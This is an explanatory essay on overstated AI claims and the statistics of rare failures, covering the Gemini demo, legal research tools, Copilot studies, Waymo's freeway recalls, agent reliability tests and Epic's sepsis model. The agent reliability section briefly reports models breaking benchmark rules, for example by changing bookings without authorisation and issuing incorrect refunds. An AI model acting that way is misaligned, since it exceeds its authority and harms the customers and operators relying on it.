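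Sissie Hsiao, a Google vice president, defended the video at a conference covered by Fortune (2023), saying, "All the prompts and the model responses are real." Oriol Vinyals, who co-led Gemini's development, said the video illustrated what products built with Gemini "could look like" and that Google had made it to inspire developers. The Decoder's *Gemini co-lead Oriol Vinyals addresses criticism of Google Deepmind's staged multimodal demo* (2023) reports his reply and criticism from Google staff, one of whom thought the video made such results look unrealistically easy to get. BBB National Programs' *Following National Advertising Division Inquiry, Google Voluntarily Unlists Video* (2024) records that, after an inquiry by a US advertising watchdog, Google agreed in September 2024 to remove the video from search results. The watchdog did not rule on whether the video was misleading.

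If Hsiao is right, every answer in the video came from Gemini. But the video made the task look harder than it was. Following a ball through live video is much harder than updating its position from labelled stills after two worked examples, so a viewer could overestimate Gemini even if it had succeeded on every take.

Google also compared benchmark scores selectively. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, it compared Gemini Ultra's result from an elaborate prompting method with GPT-4's result from a simpler one. When both used the simpler method, Gemini Ultra did 2.7% worse than GPT-4, according to The Decoder.

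### Legal research tools without hallucinations

Language models sometimes hallucinate, or make up false information. Courts have reprimanded lawyers for filing documents that cited cases a chatbot had invented. A tool that did not hallucinate would therefore give legal publishers a strong selling point. LexisNexis launched Lexis+ AI in October 2023, promising "hallucination-free linked legal citations". Casetext, which Thomson Reuters bought, advertised that its assistant "does not make up facts". An executive at Thomson Reuters, which owns the legal database Westlaw, said its method reduced hallucinations "to nearly zero".

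The software uses retrieval-augmented generation. It searches a database of legal documents for relevant passages, then gives them to a language model along with the user's question. This lets the model work from the text of a case instead of what it learned in training. But the answer can still be wrong if the search returns the wrong case or the model misinterprets the text.

Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024), in *Hallucination-Free?*, tested the claims with 202 questions. They registered the questions publicly before the test so they could not pick ones the tools had failed. Eighty were general questions of law, including some from bar exam preparation, and 70 concerned recent changes or differences between courts. Another 30 asked for simple facts about cases, and 22 contained a false premise. The researchers marked the answers by hand. A fourth marker marked 48 of the answers without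 seeing the original marks and agreed on 85%.

They counted an answer as hallucinated if it contained false information or cited a source that did not support it. Refusals and answers without citations counted as incomplete. The last column of the table is calculated from the others.

| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, as a share of complete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
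| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI (Thomson Reuters) | 20% | 62% | 17% | 46% |

All three hallucinated less often than GPT-4 did without a legal database. Ask Practical Law AI matched the lowest rate largely because it did not fully answer most questions.

Many of the errors would be hard for a lawyer to notice. When the researchers asked Lexis+ AI about notable opinions by Luther A. Wilgarten, a fictional judge, it named and linked to a real case in which another judge wrote the opinion. Westlaw's tool generated the claim that the Nebraska Supreme Court had reversed a decision of the US Supreme Court, which no state court can do on a question of federal law.

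Thomson Reuters first objected that the researchers had tested the wrong product. They had used only Ask Practical Law AI, which searches a collection of practical guides. A spokesperson told Law360, in *Nearly 1 In 5 Queries Cause Legal AI Tools To Hallucinate*, that AI-Assisted Research was the right tool for the researchers' questions. LawNext's *Stanford Will Augment Its Study Finding That AI Legal Research Tools Hallucinate* (2024) added that the executive's "nearly zero" remark had been about AI-Assisted Research. The objection was fair, but Thomson Reuters had turned down three requests for access to that product. After the company gave them access, the researchers found that AI-Assisted Research hallucinated about twice as often as the other two tools.

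Mike Dahn, who made the "nearly zero" remark, then replied for Thomson Reuters that its own tests showed about 90% accuracy on the questions customers ask. Two lawyers had graded each of several hundred answers, and a more senior lawyer had settled disagreements. He suggested that the Stanford questions included types that customers rarely or never ask, and pointed out that the product's home page had carried a warning about inaccuracies since launch.

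A different mix of questions could explain part of the gap between 90% and 42%. Magesh and colleagues chose difficult questions and do not present their rates as estimates for everyday use. However, the tools were most accurate on questions with a false premise, which are probably the least typical, and less accurate on the kinds lawyers commonly ask. Dahn's reply did not include the company's questions or marking criteria, so readers could not tell how much of the gap came from stricter marking.

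LexisNexis defended a narrower claim in *Stanford Study Finds Lexis+ AI Provides Accurate Responses*, saying that it promised "not perfection", but only that linked citations would be free of hallucinations. If this means only that each link leads to a real document, the Wilgarten answer meets the promise. Magesh and colleagues object that a tool that cited *Brown v. Board of Education* in answer to every question would meet it too. LexisNexis also used the Stanford study to advertise that Lexis+ AI gave accurate answers at more than three times the rate of Ask Practical Law AI.

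### "55% faster" with Copilot

GitHub's Copilot suggests code as a programmer types. The best-known figure for its benefit comes from a randomised trial by researchers at GitHub, its owner Microsoft, and MIT (Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues, *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity*, 2023).

In one experiment, researchers recruited 95 programmers through a freelancing website and gave 45 of them Copilot. Everyone had to write a toy web server in JavaScript that passed twelve tests, which they could see and run as often as they liked. Pay rose with speed, from $20 for taking more than 150 minutes to $160 for finishing within 30. Among the 35 people in each group who completed the exercise, those with Copilot took 71 minutes on average and the others took 161, a difference of 55.8% (95% confidence interval: 21% to 89%).

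The study's design supports a claim only about this exercise. Peng and colleagues wrote that benefits might vary between tasks and programming languages, and that they had not studied collaboration on large projects or examined the quality of the code.

Later authors often left out such limits. *Sea Change in Software Development* (2023) cites the trial, adds data on how often programmers accepted Copilot's suggestions, and claims strong evidence of large effects "across a very broad range of use cases". But accepted suggestions don't necessarily save time. *The Role of GitHub Copilot on Software Development* (2025) repeats the 55% as a demonstration of Copilot's effectiveness without mentioning the toy web server. It also cites a six-week experiment at ANZ Bank in which the Copilot group finished tasks 42% faster, so the trial is not the only study to find a large gain.

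By 2026 the number was cited across most of the literature on AI and programmers' productivity, and *Vibe Coding* (Michels, Abu Ghazaleh and colleagues, 2026) calls it the "canonical" figure. The paper seems to credit it to a later version of Copilot based on GPT-4, but the trial took place in May and June 2022, when Copilot still used an older model called Codex.

Michels and colleagues compare the figure with results from field experiments in which programmers with AI tools completed 26% more tasks a week, and from METR's trial, in which experienced programmers were 19% slower with AI tools. They conjecture that AI speeds up work on new code but helps less, or even hurts, in large established projects, though no study in their review was designed to test this.

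The 55.8% cut in task time and the 26% rise in completed tasks could both be right. A programmer who needed 55.8% less time for every task would complete 126% more of them. But if Copilot sped up only 37% of the programmer's work by that much and left the rest unchanged, the increase would be 26%. A manager who applied the trial's figure to the whole week would then expect almost five times the real gain.

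### Deception, selection or optimism

A company that overstates what its product can do may be lying, may be showing true but unrepresentative results, or may sincerely believe the claim. Sincere overestimates often come from the planning fallacy, a term that the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky introduced in 1979 for people's tendency to underestimate how long their own projects will take, even when they know that similar projects overran. People do this because they imagine the steps going to plan instead of asking how such projects usually turn out. A developer who sees each remaining failure as a bug to fix next month can overestimate a system in the same way.

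A bold claim attracts customers and investors at launch, whereas the evidence against it arrives months later, if at all. A vendor that describes its product cautiously looks worse than its rivals. These commercial incentives can tempt executives to lie, but they also lead marketing staff to choose the best take of a demonstration and companies to promote managers who believe in the product. A motive to exaggerate is therefore poor evidence of deception.

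| Explanation | What people in the company believe | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Deception | The product is worse than the claim | Internal test results or forecasts well below the public claim |
| Selection without deceit | Each published result is genuine, and showing the best is normal | Records of many unpublished attempts, and a gap that closes when the company reports all of them |
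| Sincere optimism | The claim is true or soon will be | Internal budgets and deadlines that rely on the claim, and that the company then misses |

Independent audits would also help distinguish deliberate exaggeration from optimism. Companies that make more modest claims once they expect an audit probably knew that their earlier claims were too high, or at least had not looked closely. Optimistic companies would be more likely to repeat their claims and fail the audit.

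Flyvbjerg and colleagues used a different test for transport projects. They reasoned that honest forecasters would learn from their mistakes, but found that cost estimates had not improved in 70 years. This is evidence against simple error as the explanation, but less clearly against the planning fallacy, which can persist despite long experience.

The Tesla emails are unusually good evidence because they record what Musk thought at the time. He knew that the cars on sale could not do what the video showed, so optimism cannot explain the present-tense text. He may well have believed that an update would soon make the text true. A developer can deceive people about what a product does now while being optimistic about what it will do later, and the optimism may make the deception feel harmless.

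Google's Gemini video seems more like selective presentation than a plan to hide how it was made, since anyone could read the prompts in Google's blog post on the day of the launch. However, Google must have known that most viewers would never see the post.

Thomson Reuters' internal accuracy figure of about 90% is compatible with "nearly zero" hallucinations only if "hallucination" excludes most wrong answers. Magesh and colleagues found that one company executive seemed to use the word only for invented cases, statutes and regulations, while another defined it as plausible but completely false responses. A buyer could easily take the claim to cover all wrong answers when the speaker meant only some of them.

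Other authors later singled out the striking Copilot figure and repeated it without its conditions. Peng and colleagues had published their caveats, and their participants had underestimated the time they saved, so this selection did not depend on deceit or optimism from the people who produced the figure.

### Why the best claim disappoints

Suppose five vendors sell equally good assistants, each of which would complete 70% of a buyer's tasks. Every vendor tests its assistant on 100 randomly chosen tasks of this kind and publishes the result, whatever it is. Chance gives each result a standard error of 4.6 percentage points. The highest of the five results will on average be 1.16 standard errors too high, so a buyer who picks the assistant with that result expects about 75% and gets 70%. With ten vendors, the buyer would expect about 77%.

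Choosing the system with the best score tends to make a buyer overestimate it, even when no vendor has selected which results to publish. A developer who publishes the best of several variants inflates a score in the same way. Economists call a similar effect in auctions the winner's curse, because the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the value of what was for sale.

The effect makes systematic overestimation harder to identify. The average error is zero across all five launches but about five points among the products that people buy. A survey of customers would therefore wrongly suggest that these vendors overstate their products.

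Buyers can correct for this by moving each claim towards the average for comparable products. If *m* is that average, *σ* the standard deviation of true performance between products and *s* the standard error of the claim, and if both kinds of variation are roughly normal, the best estimate is

*m* + *λ*(claim − *m*), with *λ* = *σ*²/(*σ*² + *s*²).

The correction can change which product looks best. Suppose similar products average 70%, with a standard deviation of 5 points. A start-up reports 80% on 25 tasks, and an established company reports 77% on 1,000. The standard errors are about 9.2 and 1.4 points, so *λ* is 0.23 for the start-up and 0.92 for the established company. The corrected estimates are about 72% and 76%, so the buyer should prefer the established company's product even though its reported score is lower.

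In practice *s* has to include differences in test material as well as luck. One vendor may have tested on tidy documents and another on poor scans, both in good faith, and testing on more documents of the same kind would not remove that difference. A buyer who tries the chosen product on a fresh sample of their own tasks gets an estimate that isn't inflated by how the product was chosen.

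## Why early data say little about rare failures

A buyer who tries a new system on 400 of their own tasks can estimate its everyday success rate fairly well. A failure that happens once in 10,000 tasks can still make the system unfit for use, but the trial is almost useless for detecting it, because there is a 96% chance that it won't occur in those 400 tasks.

### The rule of three

Suppose a system fails with probability *p* on each trial, independently of the other trials. The chance that it gets through *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* that would produce such a clean record only 5% of the time:

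(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so the bound is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

After 1,000 trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 0.3%, or one failure in 333 uses. A company that ran the system 10,000 times a day could still see 30 failures a day. The true rate may be much lower, or even zero, but the trials can't establish that. One failure in *n* trials raises the bound to about 4.7/*n*, and two failures raise it to about 6.3/*n*.

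The rule assumes that the trials resemble real use and that testers notice every failure. A buyer learns less from a thousand near-identical requests than from a thousand varied ones. If the developer chose easy requests, the bound applies only to easy requests.

### Miles without a death

Human drivers set a demanding standard for driverless cars because they cause few deaths for the distance they drive. In the United States in 2013, there were 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, a fleet would have to drive 3/(1.09 × 10⁻⁸), or about 275 million miles, without a death before anyone could be 95% confident that it was at least as safe. In *Driving to Safety*, a RAND report, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated that 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. Google's test fleet had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous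 mode by the end of 2015.

Developers usually want to claim that their cars are safer than human drivers, and this takes far more driving. With *λ*₀ for the human death rate and *λ*₁ for the car's lower one, the required mileage is

*n* = *λ*₁ [(1.645 + 0.842)/(*λ*₀ − *λ*₁)]².

The first number in the brackets sets the confidence level at 95%. The second gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a real improvement. For a car that is 20% safer than human drivers, the formula gives 11 billion miles, or about 500 years for the same 100 cars. Kalra and Paddock also give 5 billion miles, but a test of that length would miss the improvement half the time. The formula squares the difference between the two rates, so small improvements are especially hard to prove. Proving a 5% improvement would take 215 billion miles.

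| | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human rate per 100 million miles | 1.09 | 77 | 190 |
| Miles without any such event to show parity | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Miles to show a 20% improvement | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that such formulas rely on the normal distribution, which is inaccurate when crashes are few. The inaccuracy hardly matters for a car that is 20% safer, because the fleet would have about 99 deaths. For a car that is 90% safer, however, the formula gives 70 million miles, which must be too low, because even a record without deaths would need 275 million miles to show only parity. An exact calculation gives about 435 million miles with at most one death. Showing that a much safer car is safer could therefore take hundreds of millions of miles instead of billions.

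All these figures are based on a fixed, known human death rate, but the actual rate fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013. A car that matched human drivers at the start of a long test might therefore be worse than them by the end.

A contributor to *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a thread on a mailing list for safety engineers, asked why Kalra and Paddock assumed only 100 cars. A fleet of 100,000, each driven for an hour a day on 250 days a year, would cover 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. This is correct, but customers would own most of a fleet that size, so the evidence would arrive years after the launch it was supposed to justify.

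Another contributor to *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* raised the deeper objection that nobody judges a car by its mileage alone. Engineers have already designed and tested it carefully, so the driving record should be judged by how much it adds to their confidence. Suppose a car's death rate is either a tenth of the human rate or three times the human rate. Driving 100 million miles without a death is 24 times as likely at the lower rate. Engineers who were 90% confident of the lower rate beforehand should then be 99.5% confident, and a sceptic who started at 10% should be at 72%.

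This reasoning makes much smaller mileages useful, but the result depends heavily on the engineers' starting confidence in their design. If they were too optimistic, the result will also be too optimistic.

### The long tail

Testing also helps engineers find and fix faults. Progress is quick if a few faults cause most failures, and slow if there is a long tail of many kinds of situation that are each rare but together cause a large share of them.

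Suppose there are 1,000 hazards, such as a mattress on the road or a police officer waving cars through a red light. Each occurs on average once in 10 million miles, and the car fails whenever it meets one, so it fails about once every 10,000 miles. The chance of meeting a particular hazard at least once in a million miles is 1 − *e*^(−0.1), or 9.5%. A million miles of testing will therefore reveal about 95 of the 1,000 hazards.

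If the engineers fix all 95, the other 905 remain, and the car now fails about once every 11,000 miles. Fixing the cause of every failure they saw has reduced the failure rate by less than 10%.

| Miles tested | Hazards found and fixed | Fall in the failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 95 | 9.5% |
| 10 million | 632 | 63% |
| 30 million | 950 | 95% |

The example assumes that hazards turn up independently, that engineers understand each one after a single failure, and that every fix works without breaking anything else. In practice, some fixes fail, which slows progress. But one failure can also alert engineers to similar hazards, and they can use simulators to test situations no car has met yet.

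Some real hazards are also more common than others. Suppose instead that ten common hazards, each occurring once in 200,000 miles, cause half of the failures, and 1,000 rare ones, each occurring once in 20 million miles, cause the other half. The car again starts with one failure every 10,000 miles. A million miles of testing reveals nearly all the common hazards and about 49 of the rare ones, and fixing them cuts the failure rate by 52%. But the second million miles cuts the remaining rate by less than 6%, because nearly all the hazards left are rare.

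A developer who extrapolated from the first million miles would expect the failure rate to halve again and badly overestimate the next version. This may be one reason engineers sincerely believe a system is nearly finished.

The developer can check for a long tail by counting the hazards that testers met exactly once. Dividing this number by the miles driven gives the Good–Turing estimate of the failure rate that will remain after all the known hazards have been fixed. In the example with equal hazards, testers would meet about 90 hazards exactly once in a million miles, so the estimate is one failure every 11,000 miles, which matches the true rate. If most of the failures in a test are of kinds nobody has seen before, many more kinds probably remain.

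### Evidence about an older version

Miles driven on earlier versions of the software are evidence about the current version's safety only if the updates haven't made it worse. Suppose a company's cars drive 275 million miles without a death, but use eleven successive versions of the software for 25 million miles each. All the miles together are just enough to show that the death rate is no higher than that of human drivers. The current version's 25 million miles show only that its rate is at most 12 deaths per 100 million miles, which is eleven times the human rate.

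Pooling the miles from all versions assumes that no update did serious harm, which is part of what the company needs to show. An update that fixes one problem can cause another, and the number of changed lines of code is a poor guide to the risk. Still, ignoring all the miles from earlier versions would be too strict, because most updates presumably improve a system.

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, pools nearly all its driverless miles in its published safety comparisons. It argues that splitting them by software version would leave too little data for each, and that recent miles dominate because the fleet has grown quickly. It also notes that researchers pool several manufacturers' systems when they study automatic emergency braking. Waymo relies on separate tests of each new version to decide whether it is safe to release.

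An AI agent can also start failing without any change to the model, because companies reorganise their databases and replace the tools the agent uses.

### Agents that have to succeed every time

Ordinary failures can also escape notice in a short trial of an AI agent. Suppose an agent that processes invoices succeeds in 95% of its runs. If the runs are independent, the chance that it succeeds in all of them is about 60% for ten runs (0.95¹⁰) and 36% for 20.

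If the agent instead always fails on the same 5% of tasks, a task that works once will work every time. Researchers have to repeat each task to tell the two cases apart.

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues tested 15 models at Princeton University, all released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used 165 tasks from GAIA, a test of general assistants that involves browsing the web and handling files, and 26 from τ-bench, in which an agent deals with simulated airline customers. They left out τ-bench's other 24 airline tasks because an earlier study had found errors in them. Each model attempted every task five times under the same conditions.

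The researchers measured a model's consistency on each task as (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of runs in which it succeeds, and averaged this over all tasks. A model that always succeeds or always fails scores 1 on that task. A model that succeeds four times out of five scores 0.36, and one that succeeds three times out of five scores 0.04. Because a model that always fails scores as high as one that always succeeds, the measure is useful only alongside accuracy.

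Consistency was low for all the models, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The researchers suggest that larger models vary more between runs because they can solve a problem in more ways. Models also differed considerably in how well they handled reworded requests, such as "end my plan" instead of "cancel my subscription", although most coped well with simulated technical faults.

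Rabanser and colleagues combined consistency, robustness to such changes, and the accuracy of the models' stated confidence into an overall reliability score. Over 24 months of releases, that score improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA, while accuracy rose much faster. Some components improved more than others. Newer models' stated confidence matched their results more closely, and they were less likely to break τ-bench's rules, such as the rule against changing a booking without authorisation. Incorrect charges and refunds were the most common violations.

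The study used only two benchmarks and one set of agent software for each, and other software might produce different results. It also predates GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, but *Humanity's First Exam* found a similar gap between succeeding once and succeeding consistently in newer models.

The researchers left rule-breaking out of the overall score because an average can hide rare disasters. Even their separate results for rule-breaking reveal little about the rarest disasters. Each model ran 26 tasks five times, for 130 runs in total, so by the rule of three, a model with no severe violations in testing could still commit one as often as once in 43 runs. The actual upper limit is higher because repeated runs of the same task are not independent.

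Rare failures matter more when no one checks the agent's work. Rabanser and colleagues note that programming assistants became popular despite their inconsistency because a programmer usually reviews the code. An agent that issues refunds unsupervised lacks that protection.

### Mild events as stand-ins for severe ones

Deaths are too rare to count in early deployment, so safety researchers often count injuries or minor crashes instead. In the 2013 figures, reported injuries were about 70 times as common as deaths, so 3.9 million miles without an injury could be enough to show that a fleet's injury rate is no higher than that of human drivers.

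Mild events can be used to estimate severe ones if the new system changes both by about the same proportion. Suppose a driverless fleet has 80% fewer injury crashes than human drivers. If each of those crashes is more than five times as likely to kill someone as a human driver's injury crash, the fleet will cause more deaths than human drivers. Waymo warns of a similar problem with counting serious injuries without deaths. A system whose serious crashes were nearly all fatal would look much safer than it was, so Waymo counts the two together.

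Injury statistics might also understate how many deaths driverless cars prevent. Speeding and drink-driving cause many of human drivers' fatal crashes, and driverless cars are designed not to speed and cannot drive drunk.

Human takeovers, or disengagements, are even easier to count than injuries, but they are a worse measure of safety. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* points out that the number of disengagements depends on a company's routes and testing strategy as well as its software. A company could lower its count by testing on easier roads.

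Some dangerous mistakes usually cause no injury. A car that drives into a closed lane will often leave it without hitting anything, so the mistake doesn't appear in injury statistics until a car hits someone, such as a road worker.

### Waymo's record

By June 2026 Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. The company's own analysis found that they had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 it estimated for human drivers over the same distance. That is about 180 crashes instead of more than 1,000, so chance cannot explain the difference.

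The comparison depends on some assumptions. Waymo raised the human crash rate to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that people don't report to the police. Without this adjustment, the reduction would still be about 74%. The company also weighted the human rates by where its cars drive, because crashes are more common in dense parts of a city. The human rates include crashes by drunk and distracted drivers, so the result does not show that Waymo's cars are 82% safer than a sober, attentive driver.

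An outside study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body that insurers fund, reached a similar result with older data. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (IIHS, 2026) reports that Waymo's cars were in 81% fewer injury crashes than human drivers over about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. They were also in 68% fewer crashes of the kind that people would normally report to the police.

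The second figure is based on only 64 crashes. The results also varied widely between cities, from 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix to 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small. The researchers had to judge from written descriptions which crashes a person would have reported. They also relied on Waymo for the mileage, which companies do not have to disclose. Other robotaxi companies had not published their mileage, so the study could not calculate their crash rates.

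Waymo reports a 95% reduction in crashes that caused serious injury or death, which is evidence against the worry that its cars have fewer but deadlier crashes. However, it had only about three such crashes, where human drivers would have had about 58, and Waymo accepts that it has not driven far enough to draw a conclusion about deaths alone.

The 82% applies only to surface streets. Waymo left freeways out of the comparison because its cars had driven too few miles on them, and a serious problem appeared there in 2026. The Washington Times (2026) reports that Waymo's cars in the Phoenix area drove past ramp-closure signs into construction zones once on 11 April and five times on 19 April. On 18 May, seven cars drove between the cones that closed a lane in the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo restricted its freeway driving and in June recalled 3,871 vehicles. It said the software had failed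 to recognise the construction zones or had given too much priority to avoiding other hazards.

The problem recurred in November, when three cars entered an active construction closure on Route 101 near Burlingame. In a separate incident, a car appeared to try to pass highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic. Starting 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways, calling its driverless operations there an "imminent hazard to public safety". According to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, the department stressed that the incidents came after earlier restrictions and corrective action.

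Waymo then paused freeway rides nationwide. It had offered them in five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). Later that month, it issued two more recalls, which covered all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). One concerned closed freeway lanes, and the other concerned cars that failed to stay stopped for police hand signals.

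These failures show that Waymo had either misunderstood the fault after the spring incidents or fixed only part of it. They are consistent with the 82% figure, because they happened on roads that the comparison left out. Finding out whether Waymo's cars crash more often than human drivers on freeways would take a comparison of crash rates there. But anyone who had taken the record on city streets as proof that the cars could handle freeways would have overestimated the cars.

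*California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that Waymo told Newsweek nobody was hurt and nothing was hit in the Route 101 incidents. That is weak evidence that such mistakes are harmless, because there were only three incidents. The approximation 3/*n* is inaccurate for so few trials, but the exact formula, 1 − 0.05^(1/3), gives a 95% upper confidence bound of 63% on the chance of a collision each time a car enters a construction zone.

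The three cars were not independent trials, because they ran similar software and met the same closure. The spring incidents also came in clusters, with five on one day in Phoenix and seven on another day in the Bay Area. Human drivers mostly make mistakes separately, but a flaw in shared software can affect every car that meets the same situation. A fleet can therefore go a long time without failing and then fail many times in one day, when roadworks or a police operation creates a situation the software cannot handle.

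## Clinical AI: from the developer's data to the hospital and the patient

A medical AI system can be accurate at the hospitals where its developer built it but inaccurate at others. Developers often train a system on the records or images of past patients, then test it on other patients from the same hospitals. Even an honest test of this kind is weak evidence of how the system will perform at other hospitals. External validation addresses this by testing the system on data from places and people that played no part in its development.

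A new hospital's patients may be sicker than those in the training data. Cancer treatment, for instance, can cause fevers and abnormal blood results that a model trained mostly on other patients might mistake for infection. A different scanner may produce darker images than the ones the model was trained on. Nurses may record temperatures every hour at one hospital and every six hours at another, and doctors may order tests earlier or later. The developer and the hospital may also define the disease differently, so a model can predict exactly what its developer trained it to predict and still miss patients whom the hospital considers ill.

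### AUC and predictive value

Studies of medical AI usually report the area under the curve, or AUC. This is the probability that the model gives a higher risk score to a randomly chosen patient who develops a disease than to a randomly chosen patient who does not. A perfect model has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5.

A hospital sets a threshold, and the software alerts staff when a patient's score passes it. The positive predictive value, the share of flagged patients who have the disease, depends heavily on how common the disease is.

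Suppose a model has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%, so it flags 80% of patients with the disease and wrongly flags 10% of those without it. On a ward where 200 of 1,000 patients have the disease, it flags 160 of them and 80 others, so its predictive value, the share of flagged patients who have the disease, is 67%. On a ward where only 20 of 1,000 have it, the model flags 16 of them and 98 others, and the predictive value is 14%. The model's sensitivity and specificity are the same on both wards, but its predictive value is lower on the second because fewer patients there have the disease.

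### The Epic Sepsis Model

About a third of patients who die in US hospitals have sepsis, and early treatment improves their chances. More than half of US hospitals use medical records software from Epic, which released its sepsis model in 2018. The model uses data in each patient's record to calculate a risk score every 15 minutes. Jercich reports in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that Epic had developed and tested the model on 405,000 patient encounters.

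In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) report the test of this model mentioned earlier, which they ran at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system. They found an AUC of 0.63, while Epic's own documentation had given a range of 0.76 to 0.83, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*. The table shows the results at the alert threshold Michigan used. The number of correct alerts is calculated from the other figures.

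| | Hospitalisations |
|---|---|
| All | 38,455 |
| With sepsis | 2,552 (7% of all) |
| Flagged by the model | 6,971 (18% of all) |
| Flagged, with sepsis | 843 (12% of those flagged) |
| With sepsis but not flagged | 1,709 (67% of those with sepsis) |
| Flagged, with sepsis, and without timely antibiotics | 183 (7% of those with sepsis) |

The model missed two-thirds of sepsis cases, and seven in eight hospitalisations it flagged did not involve sepsis. Most of the correct alerts added little, because clinicians gave those patients antibiotics in time anyway. Staff would have had to check 38 flagged hospitalisations to find one patient whose treatment was late.

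Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, attributed the gap between 0.63 and Epic's figures to different definitions of sepsis. He explains in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic identified cases from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently. Epic also counted sepsis as starting when a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan researchers used criteria closer to those of US health agencies and left out scores calculated after clinicians had intervened. Singh accepted that Epic's analysis was not wrong on its own terms, but thought its definition was not the one that mattered to hospitals or patients.

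University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) describes a later Michigan study of 77,000 adults that showed how much the timing of predictions matters. The AUC was 0.87 when the researchers counted predictions from the whole hospital stay, 0.62 when they counted only those made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and 0.53, hardly better than guessing, when they counted only those made before a doctor had ordered a blood culture. The researchers suspect that the model relied partly on orders for cultures and antibiotics, which doctors place when they already think a patient may have sepsis. Such a model can score well in a retrospective test without warning doctors of anything they don't already suspect.

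Epic disputed the 2021 study, arguing that Michigan's threshold was low and suited a rapid response team that wanted to check many patients, and that a higher one would give doctors and nurses fewer false alarms. This is true, but a higher threshold would also have missed more than 67% of cases. The choice of threshold also can't explain the low AUC, which takes every possible threshold into account. Epic made a stronger objection when it complained that the researchers had skipped the tuning a hospital should do before using the model, because local adjustment can improve how well a model ranks patients.

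Epic also pointed out that the model would probably have identified 183 patients whom clinicians might otherwise have missed. According to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*, its spokesperson cited a study of 11,500 patients at Prisma Health in South Carolina, in which the system was associated with a 4% reduction in deaths among sepsis patients. The Michigan study did not measure deaths, so both results could be right. However, a hospital that introduces sepsis alerts may also improve its sepsis care in other ways, so the association does not show how much of the reduction, if any, was due to the alerts.

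Michigan was also a difficult place for the model. University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that, across nine hospitals, the model did worse where more patients had sepsis, cancer or several illnesses at once. Conditions can also change within a hospital. When COVID-19 arrived, sepsis alerts jumped at 24 hospitals even though cancelled operations had reduced the number of patients, according to Piatek's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*.

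### The second version

In 2022 Epic released a new version that it had trained on Sepsis-3, a common research definition of sepsis, and that hospitals could retrain on their own records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 patient encounters at four US health systems, all of which had retrained it. Epic had reported AUCs of 0.83 to 0.86, and the researchers found 0.82 to 0.92, so this time the developer's claim held up. The AUC was still between 0.80 and 0.90 when they counted only predictions made before clinicians had ordered antibiotics or relevant tests.

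| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Encounters with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Threshold that catches 60% of cases (scores run from 0 to 100) | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Predictive value at that threshold | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

MetroHealth had the highest AUC, but its alerts were correct less often than Oregon's because fewer of its patients had sepsis. The thresholds also varied widely, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could miss far more cases than it expected.

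The old version's AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 on the same patients, so Epic's original claim may have been about right for some hospitals and badly wrong for others.

The new results have limits. Epic advises hospitals not to rely on scores from a patient's first hour if no blood count is available, so the researchers left out patients who developed sepsis within that hour without a blood count. These patients made up 30% of Michigan's cases, so a threshold that catches 60% of the remaining cases catches only about 42% of all cases there. However, a warning could hardly have come much earlier for the excluded patients, because they met the criteria so soon after arriving. Clinicians could also see the alerts, which may have prompted some of the tests and antibiotics that the researchers counted as signs of sepsis. The study was not designed to test whether the model saved lives.

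The same model can score very differently on the same patients, depending on how its predictions are counted. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, tested version 2 of a sepsis prediction model at three Boston-area hospitals that had not retrained it. The AUC was 0.86 when they counted each patient once and 0.62 when they counted every prediction. Counting every prediction also raised the number of false alerts for each correct one from 6 to 24.

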